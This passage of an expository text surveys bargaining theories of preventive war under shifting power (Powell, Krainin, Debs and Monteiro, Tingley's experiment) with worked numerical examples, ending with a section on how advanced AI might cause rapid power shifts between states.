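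The remedy seems best suited to preemptive war. If both sides pull their troops back from the border and f falls from 0.15 to 0.1, a stable division exists again. p stays at 0.3, so neither state has given up any long-run strength. India and Pakistan withdrew troops from their common border in October 2002, and tensions eased. A pullback can also fail. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw ten kilometres along the whole German border, but war began within days.

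Chadefaux also gives examples of slower shifts. After the First World War, the United States was building a fleet that would soon have overtaken the British one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited both fleets, along with those of Japan, France and Italy, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, which received part of Poland in 1772 as compensation.

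These cases show that states bargain over power, but not that they would have fought otherwise. Chadefaux suspects there are many more such cases, because states hold back from arming or conquering when they foresee how others would respond. He even suggests that preemptive wars are rare because states defuse such situations in advance. He may be right, but a theory is hard to test if the absence of wars counts as evidence for it.

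Powell thinks this remedy can fail when a source of power cannot be transferred or divided. A state cannot hand over morale or military experience, though he thinks this matters little because such qualities need material strength to be effective. A first nuclear weapon is a greater difficulty because the shift in power it brings cannot be divided. The rising state may have to concede either too little to satisfy its rival or so much that it becomes the one in danger.

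The remedy may also fail when the same things provide both wealth and power. China, for example, might not be willing to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Chadefaux returns to the model of bargaining over territory but lets the two states value the future differently, whereas Fearon and Powell gave both the same discount factor, δ. War can then occur even if power changes smoothly, provided that power depends strongly enough on territory. A declining state that cares about the future wants a large share now to slow its loss of power, but a rising state that cares mainly about the present will not give up that much. Assuming that autocrats are more patient, Chadefaux infers that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair, but he admits that discount factors are hard to observe.

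Other obstacles come from third states or from domestic politics. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and Chadefaux constructs a three-state model in which such a state prefers to fight. Leaders who agree to limits may also face retaliation at home. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, was the target of an assassination attempt after he signed a naval agreement that many on the right and in the army regarded as treason. Even a willing leader cannot guarantee that a successor will keep to the agreed limits.

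If a large, rapid shift in power led to a war, we still have to explain why the states could not agree to make the shift smaller. The reason may be domestic politics or a third state that Powell's two-player model leaves out.

### Office-seeking factions and the cost of deterrence

Powell adds a domestic version of his mechanism, in which a ruling faction fights to stay in office. In a simple case, the ruling faction keeps everything that state 1 obtains. It has an even chance of staying in office under peace and is certain to stay if state 1 wins a war. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.24 to this faction, while a peaceful share x is worth only x/2, so it will not accept less than 0.48. State 2 will concede at most 0.44, so the states fight a war that would not happen if state 1 were a single decision-maker. Both factions would be better off with peace if the one out of office could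 promise to share the gains later, but it cannot commit to doing so. The ruling faction has less reason to fight if it must always give its rival a large share, because holding office is then worth less. This case is close to the main mechanism, since accepting peace shifts power from one faction to the other. But Powell says that the inefficiency condition applies only roughly, because the game has a single period and more than two players.

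His other addition does not require a shift in power. In most models of war, fighting destroys resources but maintaining an army uses none. Powell lets each state divide its resources between consumption and arms in every period, and assumes that a state which eliminates its rival can stop spending on arms. If striking first brings no advantage and the states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war whenever their combined spending on deterrence takes a larger fraction of their resources than war would destroy. With d = 0.2, combined military spending of 25% would be enough, because peace then leaves 0.75 to consume in every period and war leaves 0.8. Both states could still gain by disarming if something bound them to do it, so this too is a commitment problem, but it does not depend on the inefficiency condition. Powell illustrates it with President Eisenhower's 1953 letter to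 his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower expected that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." The letter shows that a leader took this reasoning seriously, though the United States never acted on it. The example also involves a shift in power, because Eisenhower was considering an attack before the Soviet Union acquired a large nuclear force, which would itself have shifted power.

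## Whether real shifts in power meet the condition

With d = 0.2 and very patient states, the inefficiency condition requires state 1's chance of winning to rise by more than 0.25 in a single period. Powell doubted that military power often shifts this fast. He suggested that differences in economic growth shift power too slowly to explain war in this way, though he thought it extremely hard to find realistic values for the quantities in such a simple model.

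A small shift can meet the condition only if war destroys little of the benefits. If p rose by 0.05 in a year, for example, war would have to destroy less than about 4.8% of them, even if the states were very patient.

### Where Powell looked for larger shifts

The clearest examples of large, rapid shifts in power come from legislatures. A party that gains a few seats may suddenly have a majority and the powers that come with it, then lose both at the next election. If it expects to lose, it has a reason to lock in its policies while it can, even if doing so harms it in some way. This choice resembles a declining state's decision to fight, although it involves no force.

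A party can try to lock in its policies by giving the state governor a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a spending bill. Suppose a party usually holds the governorship and its rival usually controls the legislature, but the party now controls both. A veto would let its future governors block the rival's changes. A party that expects to keep the legislature has less reason to give a governor this power, even one of its own. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo tested this idea on American states and found that fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose the veto where they were politically weak.

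De Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found a similar pattern in laws that require state agencies to follow set procedures, such as giving notice of new rules and allowing courts to review them. Democrats were more likely to pass these laws, which make existing policies harder to change, when they thought their control of the legislature was temporary. Powell considered this the strongest statistical evidence for his mechanism but admitted that it was "of limited relevance" where institutions are weak. A few seats can shift power in a legislature only because everyone accepts majority rule, and armies have no such rule for settling disputes.

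Foreign support may be a closer military equivalent. If an outside power changes sides, the balance between two others can shift suddenly, which is impossible in a model with only two actors. Powell cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of a random sample of 30 of the 139 civil wars that had begun since 1945. They found that wars were more likely to end when foreign support for one side changed, and that most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself. This is evidence that large shifts happen and matter, but it concerns how civil wars end, while Powell's argument requires shifts that both sides foresee and that lead one of them to fight. In his handbook chapter he still called the importance of shifting power "an open question".

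### Slow shifts that last

In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) answers that a shift need not be rapid if it continues long enough. Powell's condition compares what state 2 can lock in today with what state 1 will be able to lock in next period. Krainin compares it with what state 1 will be able to lock in at any later date, discounted back to today. If the two amounts add up to more than all the benefits, the states cannot remain at peace until that date.

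Suppose that p starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.02 in each of the next 20 periods, with d = 0.2 and δ = 0.99. As a share of all present and future benefits, state 2 can lock in 0.56 today. The table adds this to state 1's claim at different dates:

| Periods from now | State 1's chance of winning | State 1's lock-in value, discounted to today | Sum with state 2's 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.253 | 0.813 |
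| 10 | 0.50 | 0.362 | 0.922 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.413 | 0.973 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.458 | 1.018 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.414 | 0.974 |

Powell's condition uses only the first row, where the sum is far below 1. None of the later yearly steps meets his condition either. But after 20 periods the sum exceeds 1, which means the two states' claims add up to more than there is to divide. Even if state 1 gave state 2 all the benefits for 20 periods and then took only its minimum, state 2 would receive 0.542 of the total, less than the 0.56 it can get by fighting now. By the thirtieth period the sum has fallen below 1 again, because p has stopped rising while discounting has continued.

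Krainin adds that war may come only after a delay. In the example above, state 2 does best to attack immediately. Waiting one period would gain it at most that period's benefits, 0.01 of the total, but would lower its lock-in value by 0.021 in today's terms. If p stayed at 0.3 for ten periods before the same rise began, however, state 2 would lose only 0.0056 from each early period of waiting. State 1 could make up that loss out of current benefits, so the states could remain at peace for ten periods and then fight. A historian who looked only at those ten periods might conclude that both states had accepted the coming shift.

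This brings Powell's theory closer to power transition theory, an older theory that explains major wars by the gradual rise of a challenger over decades. Krainin's condition depends on the total rise, how long the rise takes and how much the states care about the distant future, so the size of yearly shifts alone cannot show whether the condition has often held. In the example, δ must be above about 0.988, so even a state 2 that discounts the future by only 2% a year would not meet the condition. State 2 must also foresee a 20-year rise. Governments have often been wrong about which countries would keep growing, and an expected rise that might stop early is a weaker reason to fight.

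Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they miss some wars. In a game in Powell's handbook chapter, the rising state makes every offer. The declining state then gets none of what peace saves, and its future is worth only what it could get by fighting later. With the numbers above, the states would fight at any δ higher than about 0.965. At δ = 0.99, a single rise of slightly more than half a percentage point would be enough to cause war. On these assumptions, the shifts from economic growth no longer look too small. The problem is instead that great powers would have to fight over very small changes.

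Any theory in which slow shifts in power cause war must also explain why many of these shifts pass peacefully. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, suggest that a rising state may keep trade barriers in place to reduce what the declining state could win in a war. The rising state can remove the barriers after the shift if there has been no war. In their main model, a war makes the barriers permanent.

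Their idea works in the earlier example with δ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.4, where state 2 could get 5.6 from war and at most 4.96 from peace. If barriers reduce the benefits by a fifth, war is worth 4.48 to state 2, while peace is worth up to 4.76 because the barriers disappear next period. State 1 gives up a fifth of one period's benefits and avoids a war.

Liu and Wen apply this to trade between the United States and China. They argue that the remaining trade barriers gave the United States less reason to start a trade war before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and that removing them helped cause the trade war that began in 2018. This "war" consists mainly of tariffs, so the case provides little evidence about armed conflict. Liu and Wen also mention work by Schram on declining states that use low-level conflict to slow a rival's rise, and by Krainin and colleagues on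 access to capital markets. A shift that would otherwise have met the condition may therefore not cause war, because the states found a damaging way to avoid fighting.

### When the shift comes from a decision to arm

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro trace most large, rapid shifts in power to decisions to arm. The running example shows why the threat of war deters a large weapons programme that the rival can see. Suppose state 1 could raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 by arming. State 2 would attack before the weapons were ready, and state 1 would get the 2.4 it expects from war, minus what it had spent on arms. State 1 can get at least 2.4 without arming, so it gains nothing by arming. A programme that would raise p by only 0.2 is too small to make war certain, so state 1 might go ahead with it. Large shifts may therefore be rare partly because the threat of war deters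 states from attempting them. If so, their rarity is not evidence that they would be harmless.

If state 1 can arm in secret, it may hope to present state 2 with a fait accompli. Knowing this, state 2 may attack on suspicion alone. Suppose δ = 0.9 and state 2 makes the offers but cannot tell until next period whether state 1 has armed. Peace is worth 7.6 to state 2 if state 1 has not armed. If state 1 has armed, peace is worth 4.72, because state 2 keeps 0.76 of today's benefits and 0.44 of those in each later period. Attacking today is worth 5.6, so state 2 attacks if it believes the chance that state 1 has armed is above about 69%.

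A less destructive war lowers this threshold. If fighting destroyed only a tenth of the benefits, state 2 would attack once it saw about a 31% chance that its rival was arming. If that estimate were accurate, about seven in ten such attacks would hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro likewise find in their own model that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is that the target is innocent. They illustrate this with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States expected to win easily and attacked on ambiguous evidence of weapons of mass destruction, but investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

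Iraq fits this account better than Powell's. With complete information, the United States would have known that no large shift in power was coming, and this reason for war would have disappeared. The commitment problem still matters, because a promise by Iraq not to arm would have had little credibility if nobody could check it, but it leads to war only when combined with uncertainty about the weapons.

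Krainin's result challenges the more general claim that preventive war requires such uncertainty. Debs and Monteiro can set economic growth aside only if a shift has to be rapid to cause war. If a slow, visible rise over 20 years is enough, two fully informed states may fight without either having made a secret decision. Threatening to attack is also less useful against growth than against a weapons programme, because a state would have to make itself poorer to comply.

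The disagreement is therefore about which shifts are large enough, and the answer may differ from war to war. Debs and Monteiro have the stronger case where one weapon would change the balance and inspectors cannot easily find it. Krainin's argument suits great-power rivalries, where both sides can follow each other's growth for decades, but it assumes more patience and foresight on their part.

### A laboratory test

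These theories are hard to test on historical wars because nobody can measure how much a leader cared about the future. A laboratory experiment can set this directly. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* uses a game based on Fearon's model of preventive war, played for real money. One player proposes how to divide a resource, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection costs both players something and leads to a lottery for the whole resource. If they agree, they may play again, but the lottery odds shift in one player's favour.

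A fixed probability of another round, known to both players, replaces the discount factor. If another round is unlikely, the player who will become weaker has little to fear from the shift and should accept a reasonable offer. If another round is likely, that player should choose the lottery while the odds are still good. Experiments on repeated play usually test the opposite prediction, that people cooperate more when they expect to meet again, because most use games in which players can punish a partner who cheats.

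Tingley found that bargaining broke down more often when another round was more likely. The effect was particularly strong among subjects who had gained experience with the game. If breakdowns came only from confusion about the rules, one would expect them to become less common with practice. Tingley also notes that an experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, using a different model, produced a similar result.

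The experiment supports one of Powell's less intuitive claims, that patience can make fighting more likely. It cannot show how often states face such a choice, because the experimenter creates the shift in power and tells both players the odds. The subjects were also individuals risking small sums, with no parliaments, generals or allies to consider. The small stakes may matter less than they seem to, since the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs. If people trust each other even less when lives are at risk, the experiment may understate the effect.

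### Advanced AI as a source of rapid shifts

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use Powell's argument to ask whether the United States, which may develop AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals, could credibly promise not to threaten their survival. If dominance is certain, such a promise is hard to believe because the gains from breaking it could outweigh any damage to America's reputation. Even an aggressive government would also make sacrifices to appear restrained until it was strong enough to act.

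Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when rivals are unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether it would use it against them. In Powell's terms, this uncertainty lowers the expected shift, Δ, so a modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports sharply different views of how likely preventive war is. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues consider it most likely, and Zachary Burdette and colleagues least likely. The paper gives reasons on both sides. Among the reasons to think war unlikely is that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make Δ, the shift in power they expect, small. Strikes or cyberattacks might also fail to stop a rival's programme, in which case a declining state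 could not lock in much by fighting. And China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which could make d, the share of the stakes that war destroys, enormous. If a war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift can meet Powell's condition.

The case for expecting war rests mainly on Δ. AI that rapidly improves itself could give one state a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues think rivals might risk nuclear war to prevent this, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Because nuclear war would be only a risk, the expected d could still be well below a half.
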